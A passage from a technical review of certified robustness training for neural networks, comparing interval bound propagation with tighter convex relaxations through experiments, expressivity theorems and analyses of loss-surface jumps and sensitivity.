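| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 40.0% | 41.1% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 34.0% | 35.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 31.5% | 30.2% | 23.4% | out of memory |

On the convolutional MNIST network, the ranking by certified accuracy is the reverse of the ranking by tightness, except that DeepZ and CROWN are out of order by 0.4 points. On the convolutional FashionMNIST network, the reversal is complete. The pattern doesn't hold in the other columns. On dense MNIST and on CIFAR-10, hBox comes last, although only IBP is looser. IBP comes first in five of the six columns, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still calls it the method of choice for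 computing bounds during training.

The exception is the dense FashionMNIST network, where CROWN-IBP (R) certifies 41.1% and IBP 40.4%. This gap is too small to mean much, since certified accuracy averaged 41.5% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points when Jovanović and colleagues repeated the IBP run with ten random seeds. Natural accuracy favors the tighter bound more clearly, at 69.6% for CROWN-IBP (R) and 54.8% for IBP. But every FashionMNIST run reused the best MNIST settings, so neither method was tuned for this dataset.

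The same check weakens IBP's win on dense MNIST. Its 74.0% was the best of ten seeds, which averaged 70.7% and went as low as 65.0%. CROWN-IBP (R) scored 70.5% in its only run, so the two are about level. Repeating the runs for the other relaxations would have taken too much computation. The seeds hardly matter on convolutional MNIST, where IBP averaged 86.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

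### hBox against IBP

Most of these comparisons don't establish that poor results come from optimisation. As noted earlier, DeepZ and CROWN are much looser than IBP on networks trained with IBP. DeepZ training may therefore score badly because few networks of this size have a high DeepZ score, rather than because the optimiser fails to find them.

hBox closes the loophole, because on every network it certifies any image that IBP certifies. On the weights that IBP training found for the convolutional MNIST network, hBox also certifies 86.8%, and its training loss there is no higher than IBP's. Nothing prevented hBox training from reaching those weights, since the architecture was the same, yet it ended at 83.7%. On the dense network, weights with an hBox score of 74.0% existed, and hBox training ended at 57.0%.

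So the shortfall can't come from a lack of good networks. Overfitting could in principle play some part, but Jovanović and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the optimisation, particularly to jumps in hBox's loss as the weights change.

IBP leads hBox in all six columns, but its 0.8-point lead on dense FashionMNIST is within the variation between seeds, and its three-point lead on convolutional MNIST depends on the learning rate.

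### Changing the rest of the training setup

Jovanović and colleagues repeated the MNIST runs at $\epsilon=0.3$ eleven times, changing one other part of the training setup each time. They tried four ways of drawing the initial weights, including the one that Shi and colleagues designed for IBP. They also replaced the penalty on the weights' absolute values (L1) with one on their squares (L2), doubled and halved the learning rate, and swapped the Adam optimiser for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In the last three runs they used only part of the training data. The table compares IBP with whichever of the four tighter relaxations did best in each case.

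| Change | Dense: IBP | Dense: best tighter | Conv.: IBP | Conv.: best tighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 70.5% | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Kaiming initialisation | 61.7% | 61.5% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Orthogonal initialisation | 71.2% | 67.5% | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| Xavier initialisation | 67.3% | 64.8% | 86.1% | 77.7% |
| Shi's initialisation | 67.6% | 65.8% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| L2 penalty | 71.0% | 69.6% | 85.8% | 85.0% |
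| Learning rate doubled | 61.1% | 70.3% | 85.7% | 72.4% |
| Learning rate halved | 74.3% | 63.4% | 86.6% | 85.9% |
| SGD | 23.8% | 11.3% | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| 10% of the data | 49.0% | 44.2% | 80.7% | 81.8% |
| 30% of the data | 64.3% | 62.8% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| 50% of the data | 69.4% | 68.6% | 85.0% | 85.3% |

IBP does better in 85 of 88 comparisons, which pair it with each of four other relaxations under eleven changes on two networks. It loses to CROWN-IBP (R) by nine points on the dense network with a doubled learning rate. It also loses narrowly to hBox on the convolutional network, once with 10% of the data and once with 50%.

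Jovanović and colleagues say that they reach the same conclusions in every setting. On the convolutional network, this holds for DeepZ and CROWN, which trail IBP by at least 15 points in every variant, but less clearly for hBox. Halving the learning rate raised hBox from 83.7% to 85.9%, within a point of IBP, so the original search had missed a better setting. The hBox evidence therefore rests mainly on the dense network, where IBP led by more than 13 points in all eleven variants.

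### Limits of the comparison

Only the MNIST experiments used the same training procedure for every method. On SVHN, training lasted 2,200 epochs for IBP and CROWN-IBP (R), but 100 for hBox, DeepZ and CROWN, starting from Wong and Kolter's settings. Jovanović and colleagues report that longer training did not help these three. On CIFAR-10, training lasted 3,200 epochs for IBP and CROWN-IBP (R) and 240 for hBox and DeepZ, which also used random projections to estimate their bounds. These differences reintroduce some of the confounding that makes the published comparisons hard to interpret.

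CROWN-IBP (R) is a better control on these datasets because it trained for as long as IBP. IBP beat it by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.4 on SVHN. But on SVHN, the CROWN-IBP (R) network had a natural accuracy of 65.8%, against 41.6% for IBP, largely because its best run kept half the weight on the natural loss and IBP's kept none. Kaulen and colleagues criticise reporting one configuration per method because natural and certified accuracy trade off against each other, so a single pair of numbers can mislead readers about which method is better overall.

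The networks also performed well below the state of the art. On CIFAR-10, IBP scored about six points lower than Shi and colleagues had achieved with it on a larger network. CROWN, the tightest relaxation, has no CIFAR-10 result.

Each score in the main comparison comes from certifying a network with the relaxation used to train it, so the choice of verifier could also affect the results. Jovanović and colleagues tested this by certifying their MNIST networks with all five relaxations. The largest improvement at $\epsilon=0.3$ was for the DeepZ-trained convolutional network, whose score rose from 69.8% to 74.0% when it was certified with CROWN. This put it ahead of the CROWN-trained network but still 13 points behind the IBP-trained one. None of the five relaxations is a complete verifier, so a network may be more robust than any of them can prove.

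The adversarial accuracies settle part of this question, because a network's true robust accuracy can't exceed its accuracy under attack. If a network's accuracy under attack is lower than the certified accuracy of the IBP-trained network, no verifier could reverse their order. The six columns of the main comparison contain 23 pairings of IBP with a tighter relaxation. In 15 of them, including all five with CROWN, the IBP-trained network's certified accuracy is higher than the other network's accuracy under attack, though in a few cases only by tenths of a point. On dense MNIST, for example, the hBox-trained network has 65.7% accuracy under attack, while the IBP-trained network has 74.0% certified accuracy.

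On MNIST, the convolutional network trained with DeepZ keeps 87.0% accuracy under attack, and the one trained with IBP keeps 89.7%. This 2.7-point gap is much smaller than the 17-point gap in certified accuracy, which could therefore mostly reflect how easy each network is to analyse. Balauca and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a complete verifier. IBP again came first on a small network, but DeepPoly beat it on a larger network at small radii.

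### The effect of the radius

Jovanović (2022) writes in *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*, a blog post about the study, that tighter relaxations "consistently" gave lower certified accuracy than IBP, but the study's appendix contains exceptions. On the dense MNIST network at $\epsilon=0.1$, DeepZ certifies 92.5%, CROWN 91.6%, CROWN-IBP (R) 90.6% and IBP 89.5%. DeepZ still leads IBP at 0.2, by 85.1% to 82.4%, but falls ten points behind at 0.3. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the paradox rarely appears at small radii and say that they chose large ones partly because the differences are clearest there. The paradox does appear at 0.1 with the convolutional network on FashionMNIST, where IBP beats every tighter relaxation by almost three points or more.

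Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) also found this dependence on the radius in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, using their own implementations of IBP, CROWN-IBP and CAP (which uses the same relaxation as DeepZ). They kept CROWN-IBP's $\beta$ at 1, so it never turned into IBP, and they certified each network with the bound used to train it. The certified accuracies below are converted from their error rates on the shallower of two CIFAR-10 networks.

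| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP (R) | CAP (DeepZ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% |
| 6/255 | 31.21% | 28.96% | 30.97% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% |

CAP's lead shrinks from seven points at 2/255 to one at 4/255 and disappears at 6/255. At 16/255, CAP trails by almost four points. The ranking also reverses on MNIST as the radius grows. At 0.1, CROWN-IBP beats IBP by 1.4 points and CAP beats it by 0.3. At 0.3, IBP certifies 89.55%, CROWN-IBP 83.72% and CAP only 52.15%, and at 0.4 Lee and colleagues could not train CAP. On SVHN they tested only a small radius, 0.01, where CAP beat IBP by almost seven points.

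The ranking of the methods reversed while the architecture and code stayed the same, so tightness alone can't explain either ranking. Any explanation of IBP's success must also explain why its advantage appears only at larger radii.

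## What theory says a tighter bound can guarantee

A tighter relaxation does carry one guarantee, and it holds at every radius. It concerns the best result that any choice of weights could achieve. Write $\mathrm{CR}(\theta,\epsilon,r)$ for the share of a fixed set of examples that relaxation $r$ certifies at radius $\epsilon$ on a network with weights $\theta$. Suppose that $r_1$ is strictly tighter than $r_2$, meaning that on every network each of its bounds is at least as close, so it certifies every example that $r_2$ certifies. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, for a given architecture,

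$$\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta,\epsilon,r_1)\;\ge\;\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta,\epsilon,r_2)$$

The proof takes the best weights for the looser relaxation, $\theta_2$, and certifies them with the tighter one:

$$\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta,\epsilon,r_2)=\mathrm{CR}(\theta_2,\epsilon,r_2)\le \mathrm{CR}(\theta_2,\epsilon,r_1)\le\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta,\epsilon,r_1)$$

The first inequality is the strict ordering, and the second holds because $\theta_2$ is one of the candidates in the last maximum. Either inequality may be an equality. For example, if the looser relaxation is exact on $\theta_2$, certifying those weights with the tighter one gives the same result.

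### Conditions of the theorem

hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, but DeepZ and CROWN are not, since both can certify far fewer images than IBP on networks trained with IBP. The reverse also happens. On the dense MNIST network that Jovanović and colleagues trained with DeepZ, DeepZ certifies 64.2% of test images at $\epsilon=0.3$ and IBP none. For such pairs the theorem gives no order at all, and IBP's best attainable certified accuracy could be the higher one. A verifier that ran both IBP and CROWN and accepted a proof from either would restore the ordering, but that would be a different relaxation from CROWN.

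The theorem also assumes a perfect optimiser, because it compares maxima over all possible weights. Gradient descent can end far below those maxima, as it did when hBox training certified fewer images than IBP training.

Finally, the theorem is about certified accuracy, whereas training minimises a certified loss. The same argument works for the loss, with minima in place of maxima, but the weights with the lowest average loss need not certify the most examples. In an invented example with two classes and two images, network P has an upper bound of $-0.1$ on the rival class's lead for both images, so it certifies both, with an average certified loss of 0.64. Network Q has bounds of $0.1$ and $-3$, so it certifies only one image, but its average loss is 0.40. Perfect optimisation would therefore lead to Q. The maximum in the theorem is also for one fixed set of examples, and the best weights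 for the training images need not be the best for the test images.

### A tighter bound can favour the worse network

Even perfectly optimising a tighter bound does not guarantee a lower true worst-case loss. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that A and B are the only two networks available.

| | True worst-case loss | Tight bound | Loose bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
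| Network B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.20 |

Both bounds are sound, and the tight one is closer to the true value on both networks. But minimising the tight bound selects B, even though A is truly better, while minimising the loose bound selects A. The guarantee about optima still holds, because the lowest tight bound, 0.45, is below the lowest loose bound, 1.00, but it only compares the bounds and doesn't cover the true values in the first column.

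An optimiser uses a bound only to rank networks, so the bound's error matters only if it differs between networks. The tight bound overestimates A's loss by 0.30 and B's by 0.15. This difference of 0.15 is larger than A's true advantage of 0.10, so the tight bound wrongly ranks B first. The loose bound has much larger errors, 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B, but it ranks A first because it overestimates B's loss by more. With other numbers, the loose bound could also give the wrong ranking.

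Tightness does limit how bad the choice can be. Let $T$ be the true loss, $U$ the bound, $\theta^*$ the truly best weights and $\theta_U$ the weights that minimise $U$. Then

$$T(\theta_U)\le U(\theta_U)\le U(\theta^*)=T(\theta^*)+\big[U(\theta^*)-T(\theta^*)\big]$$

The chosen network's loss therefore exceeds the best network's by at most the bound's error on the best network. In the example, the tight bound guarantees a loss within 0.30 of the optimum, and the loose bound guarantees one within 0.80. The network chosen with the tight bound is actually 0.10 above the optimum, while the one chosen with the loose bound is optimal. A smaller guaranteed maximum is useful, but it doesn't determine which training run will produce the more robust network.

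When researchers train with one relaxation and evaluate with a complete verifier, their scores depend on true robustness, and the theorem about certified accuracy no longer applies.

### Accurate networks that intervals can certify

IBP would be a poor choice for training if every network that it could certify were inaccurate. But the precision of interval arithmetic depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Consider the function that equals 1 for $x\le0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $x=1$, and stays there. Two ReLU networks that compute it are

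$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big)$$

On the box $[0,2]$, IBP gives $[-1,2]$ for the first network and the exact range, $[0,1]$, for the second. In the second network, each ReLU removes values that the function can't take before they propagate further.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, turn this observation into a general theorem. For any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are nearly exact on every box $B$ in that set. If $f$ ranges from $l$ to $u$ on $B$, the network's interval output $n^\sharp(B)$ satisfies

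$$[\,l+\delta,\;u-\delta\,]\subseteq n^\sharp(B)\subseteq[\,l-\delta,\;u+\delta\,]$$

Their construction divides the range of $f$ into slices of height $\delta/2$. A separate subnetwork represents each slice as a sum of small bumps on a fine grid, then clips the sum so that its interval is never taller than the slice. The intervals are exact for slices well above or below the values that $f$ takes on $B$. At most four slices lose any precision, two at each end of the range of $f$ on $B$, so the error at either end is at most $\delta$.

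Baader and colleagues add that the result applies directly to more precise relaxations, citing CROWN and DeepPoly. This again requires a relaxation whose bounds are never looser than IBP's, and both CROWN and DeepPoly can give looser bounds.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, and applies it to classifiers. If some continuous classifier is robust on a set of examples and stays at least some fixed distance from its decision threshold within their boxes, then choosing $\delta$ smaller than that distance gives a network that makes the same predictions and that IBP certifies on all those examples. The theorems assume exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) studies the same subject for the rounded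 arithmetic that computers use.

If networks can be as large as necessary, IBP can certify every example that any such classifier handles robustly. A tighter relaxation can't do better, so the best attainable certified accuracy is the same for both. A tighter relaxation can raise it only when network size is limited.

The constructions of interval-certifiable networks are enormous because they place a grid over the whole input space. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, even splitting each pixel's range in two would make $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$. Wang and colleagues show that no efficient method can produce an interval-certifiable copy of every network unless P = NP. They encode a logical formula as a network with outputs between 0 and 1, whose maximum is above $\tfrac12+\delta$ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula and at most $\tfrac12-\delta$ if none does. Approximating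 the network's range to within any $\delta<\tfrac12$ would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. (For $\delta\ge\tfrac12$ the task is trivial, because $\tfrac12$ is always an acceptable answer for both ends of the range.) An interval-certifiable copy of the network would give this approximation in one fast pass, so an efficient way to produce the copy would also solve satisfiability efficiently.

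That statement is about the hardest networks. Training is an easier problem because it doesn't require copying a given function, and any network that classifies the data robustly will do. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find an interval-certifiable network as good as an existing robust one, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed, though their theorem doesn't show which.

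### What intervals cannot certify

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a limit that appears to contradict universal approximation. Its dataset has three points on a line: $-2$ and $2$ in one class, and $0$ in the other. A perfectly robust classifier would switch class at $-1$ and $1$, halfway between the points, and so be robust at every radius below 1. A network with one hidden layer can do this. But there is no ReLU network, of any size or shape, that IBP can certify at every radius below 1.

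The proof uses the fact that if a network $f$ has $f(p)=f(q)$, some box strictly between $p$ and $q$ has an interval output that contains this value. A classifier for the three points that was robust at every radius below 1 would have to equal 0, the decision threshold, at both $-1$ and $1$. Some box inside $(-1,1)$ would then have an interval output containing 0, so IBP would fail to certify the middle point at some radius below 1.

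A small family of networks shows how this is compatible with universal approximation. For any $c$ between 0 and 1, let

$$f_c(x)=1-\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-c)}{1-c}$$

This function is positive between $-1$ and $1$ and negative beyond them, with a flat top from $-c$ to $c$. IBP bounds the two ReLUs as though both could be large at once, so around $0$ it certifies only radii below $(1+c)/2$. That limit is 0.5 at $c=0$, 0.9 at $c=0.8$, and 0.99 at $c=0.98$. IBP can therefore certify any given radius below 1 if $c$ is close enough to 1, but no single network is enough for all of them. The sides get steeper as $c$ increases, with a slope of 50 at $c=0.98$.

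Mirman and colleagues' theorem probably explains little of the large gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, although they present it as an explanation. Benchmarks require a proof at one fixed radius, but the impossibility result applies only when one network must work at every radius up to the midpoint between classes.

Their other result does cover a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. They place points on a line, spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and require the network to output exactly $1$ or $-1$ at each point. At radius $\alpha$, with $0<\alpha\le1$, IBP can't certify any such network on $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more points, however wide the network is. That threshold is nine points at $\alpha=0.5$ and 25 at $\alpha=0.1$. Each time the network's output changes direction, it needs neurons whose slopes cancel those of neurons that are already active,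 but interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of the slopes instead, so the imprecision builds up along the line. Deeper networks can remove this imprecision by clipping, as the universal approximation construction does, so using intervals here requires extra depth.

### What tighter relaxations add

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which piecewise linear functions some finite ReLU network can compute so that a given relaxation finds the exact range on every box. They study IBP, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation, which is the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, $0$ and $x$, along with the usual upper line.

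For functions of one input, tighter relaxations can be exact for more functions. All these relaxations can be exact for any function that never changes direction. IBP can't be exact for $|x|$, which takes the same value at $-1$ and $1$, whereas DeepPoly and the triangle can be exact for every convex function. The triangle is also exact for more networks that encode the same function. In a one-layer encoding of a convex function with ten bends, each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its bend, and the triangle is exact for all 1,024 resulting encodings. With its lower line fixed at 0, DeepPoly is exact for only one of them. Baader and colleagues conjecture that tighter relaxations would likewise give training more good networks to find, if the optimisation problems could be overcome.

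With two inputs the advantage disappears. Even the triangle can't be exact for any finite ReLU network that computes $\max(x,y)$. The obvious network is $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. On the box $[0,1]^2$, the triangle's upper line gives

$$y+\tfrac12(x-y)+\tfrac12=\tfrac12(x+y+1)\le\tfrac32$$

although the true maximum is 1. To rule out every other network, Baader and colleagues zoom in on a point where $x=y$ until the only ReLUs that still switch do so exactly on that line. Within that small region, they can replace the whole network with a single layer of the form above without loosening the bound, and that layer is not exact.

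A relaxation can go further by treating several ReLUs in a layer together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study the tightest possible version, which takes the convex hull of each layer's behaviour. Even this version gives inexact bounds on some networks, and the error can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the first hidden layer can output any point in the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and points on the two axes as far out as $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, which is at least 1 at all of these points. But their convex hull also contains $(1,1)$, where the expression is 0, so the relaxation can't prove a lower bound above 0.

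Mao and colleagues prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, even if the relaxation is inexact on another network for the same function. Relaxations that treat ReLUs one at a time can't achieve this for every such function. The table shows whether a network that can be bounded exactly exists for each kind of function.

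| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any piecewise linear | $\max(x,y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly, fixed lower line | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

But certification seldom needs exact bounds. If the true class leads by a clear margin, a bound with a small error still proves the prediction robust, and for any positive error there is some network on which IBP's bounds are that accurate. The "no" entries therefore don't limit certified accuracy. They suggest that a looser relaxation may need a larger or more contrived network to reach the same certified accuracy, but none of these results shows how much larger the network must be for a real dataset, or that training would find it.

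### Whether gradient descent gets there

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes IBP training of a two-layer ReLU network with random initial weights and the logistic loss. It proves that if the perturbation radius is small enough and the network is wide enough, gradient descent on the IBP loss reaches zero robust training error with high probability. Convergence is linear, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

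The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks or accuracy on new images, and it doesn't compare IBP with other methods. Jovanović and colleagues point out that existing convergence results don't carry over directly to tighter relaxations, because backsubstitution is a more complicated computation than an ordinary forward pass. The lack of a convergence theorem for CROWN or DeepZ is therefore only weak evidence that they train badly.

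The requirement of a small radius makes it hard to explain IBP's success this way, because IBP has its clearest advantage at large radii, while DeepZ often beat it at small ones. The requirement may also be more than a convenience of the proof, since the limit on alternating points shows that with one hidden layer, extra width can't always make up for a larger radius. Mao and colleagues' theoretical results on deep linear networks concern the weights that make IBP precise, not whether training converges.

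### Explanations that remain

In theory, hBox's best attainable certified accuracy is at least as high as IBP's. Tighter relaxations therefore don't always have worse optima, and hBox's lower scores than IBP most likely come from the optimisation.

More explanations are possible for DeepZ and CROWN. On a small network, their best attainable certified accuracy could be lower than IBP's, because neither is strictly tighter than IBP. Their bounds could also rank networks by robustness less accurately than IBP's do, as in the example of networks A and B. Better optimisation might then raise their certified accuracy without producing more robust networks. Or there may be good weights that gradient descent fails to reach, as Baader and colleagues suppose when they expect better optimisation to produce better networks. None of the theorems gives the radius at which IBP overtakes the others. Testing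 the optimisation explanation requires measuring how each certified loss changes as the weights change.

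## Measurements of the loss surface

Gradient descent chooses each step from the slope of the loss at the current weights. This works only if the slope predicts the loss a short distance away. The main explanation for IBP's success is that the slope often predicts it poorly under tighter relaxations. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to discontinuity, meaning that the bounds can jump as the weights change, and sensitivity, meaning that the bounds can follow complicated curves between jumps. Lee and colleagues point to smoothness, meaning how much the loss and its gradient vary from one training step to the next.

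### Discontinuity

Even a network with one adjustable weight, $w$, can produce a jump. The network takes an input $x$ in $[-1,1]$ and has two identical hidden units, both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$. The first output is one of these units plus 1. For any $w$ between $-1$ and $1$, some input makes the unit 0, so the true minimum of this output is 1.

CROWN's lower bound depends on which lower line it uses. The unit's input runs from $l=w-1$ to $u=w+1$. If $w\le0$, then $-l\ge u$, so CROWN uses the line 0 and the bound is 1. If $w>0$, it uses the line $x+w$, whose minimum is $w-1$, and adding 1 gives a bound of $w$. As $w$ rises past 0, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the network has barely changed.

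| Lower bound on the output | $w=-\tfrac12$ | $w=0$ | just above 0 | $w=\tfrac12$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, IBP and hBox | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepZ | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Balauca and colleagues treat the same bound as the loss to minimise, to show how a jump affects gradient descent. Starting from $w=0.5$ with a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent moves to 0.3 and then 0.1, and the loss falls each time. The next step lands at $-0.1$, where the loss is 1 and the slope is zero, so gradient descent stops there with a higher loss than it started with.

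(An implementation that keeps the best bound from each layer would avoid this jump, because the hidden unit is never negative. It would not avoid all of them. With the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5)$, the lower bound still jumps at $w=0$, from $-6$ to $-5$.)

hBox jumps somewhere else, at the point where a unit becomes permanently on. The network's second output is the difference between its two identical units, which is always 0. While the units are unstable, hBox only records that each lies in $[0,1+w]$, so its lower bound on the difference is $-(1+w)$, which approaches $-2$ as $w$ approaches 1. At $w=1$ both units are on, hBox tracks them exactly, and the bound jumps to 0. Just below that point the slope favours lowering $w$, although raising it slightly would make the bound exact. IBP's bound stays at $-2$ for every $w\ge1$, which is looser but continuous.

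In a larger network, any unit can cause a jump when its bounds reach $-l=u$ under CROWN or $l=0$ under hBox. CROWN-IBP (R) has the same kind of jumps as CROWN because of its final backsubstitution.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that IBP and DeepZ bounds are continuous. IBP builds its bounds from sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs, which are all continuous. DeepZ's bounds could jump where a unit changes between stable and unstable, because the formula changes there. But as $l$ approaches 0, the slope $\lambda=u/(u-l)$ approaches 1, and both of DeepZ's lines approach the exact relation for a unit that is on. As $u$ approaches 0, $\lambda$ approaches 0, and both lines approach zero, the output of a unit that is off. Backsubstitution also swaps a neuron's upper and lower expressions when its coefficient changes sign, but the coefficient is zero then, so the swap has no effect.

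### Sensitivity

DeepZ's lower bound in the table is $(1+w^2)/2$, a curve, whereas IBP's is a straight line. Sensitivity measures how curved a bound can be. To keep the algebra manageable, Jovanović and colleagues shift only the first layer's weights, by an amount $\delta$ along the gradient. The output bound is then piecewise a ratio of two polynomials in $\delta$, and its sensitivity is the highest degree that either polynomial can have.

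IBP has a sensitivity of 1 because the first layer's bounds are linear in $\delta$ and later layers don't raise their degree. Affine layers only add multiples of existing bounds, and a ReLU either leaves a bound unchanged or replaces it with zero. The same argument holds for hBox.

For DeepZ the degree grows quickly. Suppose that every layer has $M$ neurons.

1. The first affine layer gives bounds of degree 1.
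2. At the first ReLU layer, $\lambda=u/(u-l)$ is a ratio of two degree-1 polynomials. Multiplying it by the unit's input raises the degree to 2.
3. The next affine layer adds up to $M$ such fractions, each with its own denominator. Putting them over a common denominator gives a degree of up to $2M$.
4. At a later ReLU layer whose inputs have degree $N$, $u$ and $l$ may have different denominators, so $\lambda$ has degree up to $2N$. Multiplying by the input gives up to $3N$.
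5. The affine layer that follows multiplies this by $M$ again, giving $3MN$.

Each later pair of ReLU and affine layers therefore multiplies the degree by $3M$. If there are $B$ such pairs, the total is

$$2M\,(3M)^B \;=\; 2\cdot 3^B\cdot M^{B+1}$$

For a network of $L$ layers, counting affine and ReLU layers separately, $B=\lfloor L/2\rfloor-1$. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units has $B=1$ and a degree of up to 60,000. CROWN has the same limit because it uses the same upper line. CROWN-IBP (R) takes $l$ and $u$ from interval arithmetic, so $\lambda$ always has degree 1, and each ReLU layer adds 1 to the degree instead of tripling it. Its degree in the same network is at most 20,100.

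Except for the figure of 1 for IBP and hBox, which is exact, these figures are worst-case upper bounds, and the true degree may be far lower. Even for a single unstable unit, the derivation gives a degree of up to 2 for DeepZ's upper bound, but the bound is $\lambda(u-l)=u$, which has degree 1. The degree also doesn't reflect the polynomials' coefficients, so a function of very high degree can be almost straight over the distance one training step covers.

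Jovanović and colleagues show how both properties can trap an optimiser in random networks with two hidden layers of ten units. They adjust the first layer's weights to raise the lower bound of one output. In one network, the CROWN run drops at a jump and ends below the IBP run, although CROWN's surface has a higher peak. In another, the DeepZ run stops at a poor local peak while the IBP run climbs past it, even though DeepZ's bound is tighter at every point along the line. They picked the clearest cases from a number of sampled networks, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen.

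### Jumps in trained networks

To look for these properties in practice, Jovanović and colleagues trained their five-layer dense MNIST network in the ordinary way, shifted its first-layer weights along the gradient, and plotted the lower bound of one output at $\epsilon=0.15$. The hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) bounds jumped, CROWN's most often. The IBP and DeepZ bounds had no jumps, as the proof requires. Balauca and colleagues later found the same contrast between IBP and the tighter CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly on a small, adversarially trained convolutional network. They plotted each loss as a multiple of its starting value, which can make a large loss look flatter than it is but can't hide jumps.

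Certified training changes the weights, so the loss surface of an ordinary network may not resemble the surface later in certified training. Jovanović and colleagues also tested for jumps every 50 steps during certified training. For each of 100 inputs, they evaluated the loss at 500 points along a line through the current weights, extending 0.03 times the gradient in each direction. They counted a jump wherever the change in loss between two neighbouring points exceeded ten times the change between the pairs on either side, plus a small margin. They reported the share of inputs with at least one jump.

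hBox had many jumps at the start, when many units were changing between stable and unstable, and fewer as the units settled. CROWN became the more discontinuous of the two later on, because more of its units stayed unstable. The count is fairly crude. One small jump counts as much as several large ones, and a relaxation with larger gradients has a longer line on which to find them.

By the end of training, the networks trained with CROWN and hBox had far fewer jumps under their own relaxation than the ordinary network did, but their certified accuracy was still poor. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the jumps harmed training at an earlier stage. hBox's early peak is consistent with that explanation, but the final plots, which all use a single input, are equally consistent with some other cause.

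The sensitivity measurements are less informative because Jovanović and colleagues did not measure curvature during training. They took the logarithm of the formula above, counting only the ReLU layers with at least one unstable unit, so the resulting curve mostly tracks the number of such layers. IBP scores zero by definition, and DeepZ scores highly from very early in training because a layer needs only one unstable unit to count.

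### Adding jumps on purpose

One experiment comes closer to testing whether jumps cause the damage. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP in two ways. The continuous version widens every interval by a constant $\omega$ at both ends before each ReLU layer. The discontinuous version widens each end by an amount that varies between 0 and $\omega$ in a sawtooth pattern, with $F$ teeth per unit. The discontinuous version is always tighter, and its average looseness is about the same for any $F$. The table gives the certified accuracy on the convolutional MNIST network at $\epsilon=0.3$, averaged over four seeds.

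| $\omega$ | Continuous | $F=1$ | $F=10$ | $F=100$ | $F=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 83.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 68.0% | 11.3% |

With $\omega=2$, adding teeth lowers the accuracy from 78.3% to 11.3%, the score of a constant guess. Since tightness hardly changes along the row, the sawtooth must be responsible. The sawtooth doesn't completely isolate the effect of jumps, because it also makes the bound steeper between them, by a factor of $1+\omega F$. At $\omega=0.5$ even a thousand teeth per unit make almost no difference, and in every row the benefit of a tighter bound outweighs the harm from a few jumps. So jumps can ruin training, depending on their size and number, but nobody has shown that the natural jumps in CROWN or hBox are large and numerous enough to do so.

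### Smoothness in theory

A continuous loss can still be hard to minimise if its gradient keeps changing direction. Backsubstitution leaves a bound of the form $p\cdot x'+q$ on each logit difference, where $p$ and $q$ depend on the weights. Lee and colleagues treat IBP as the special case $p=0$, since it discards all dependence on the input.

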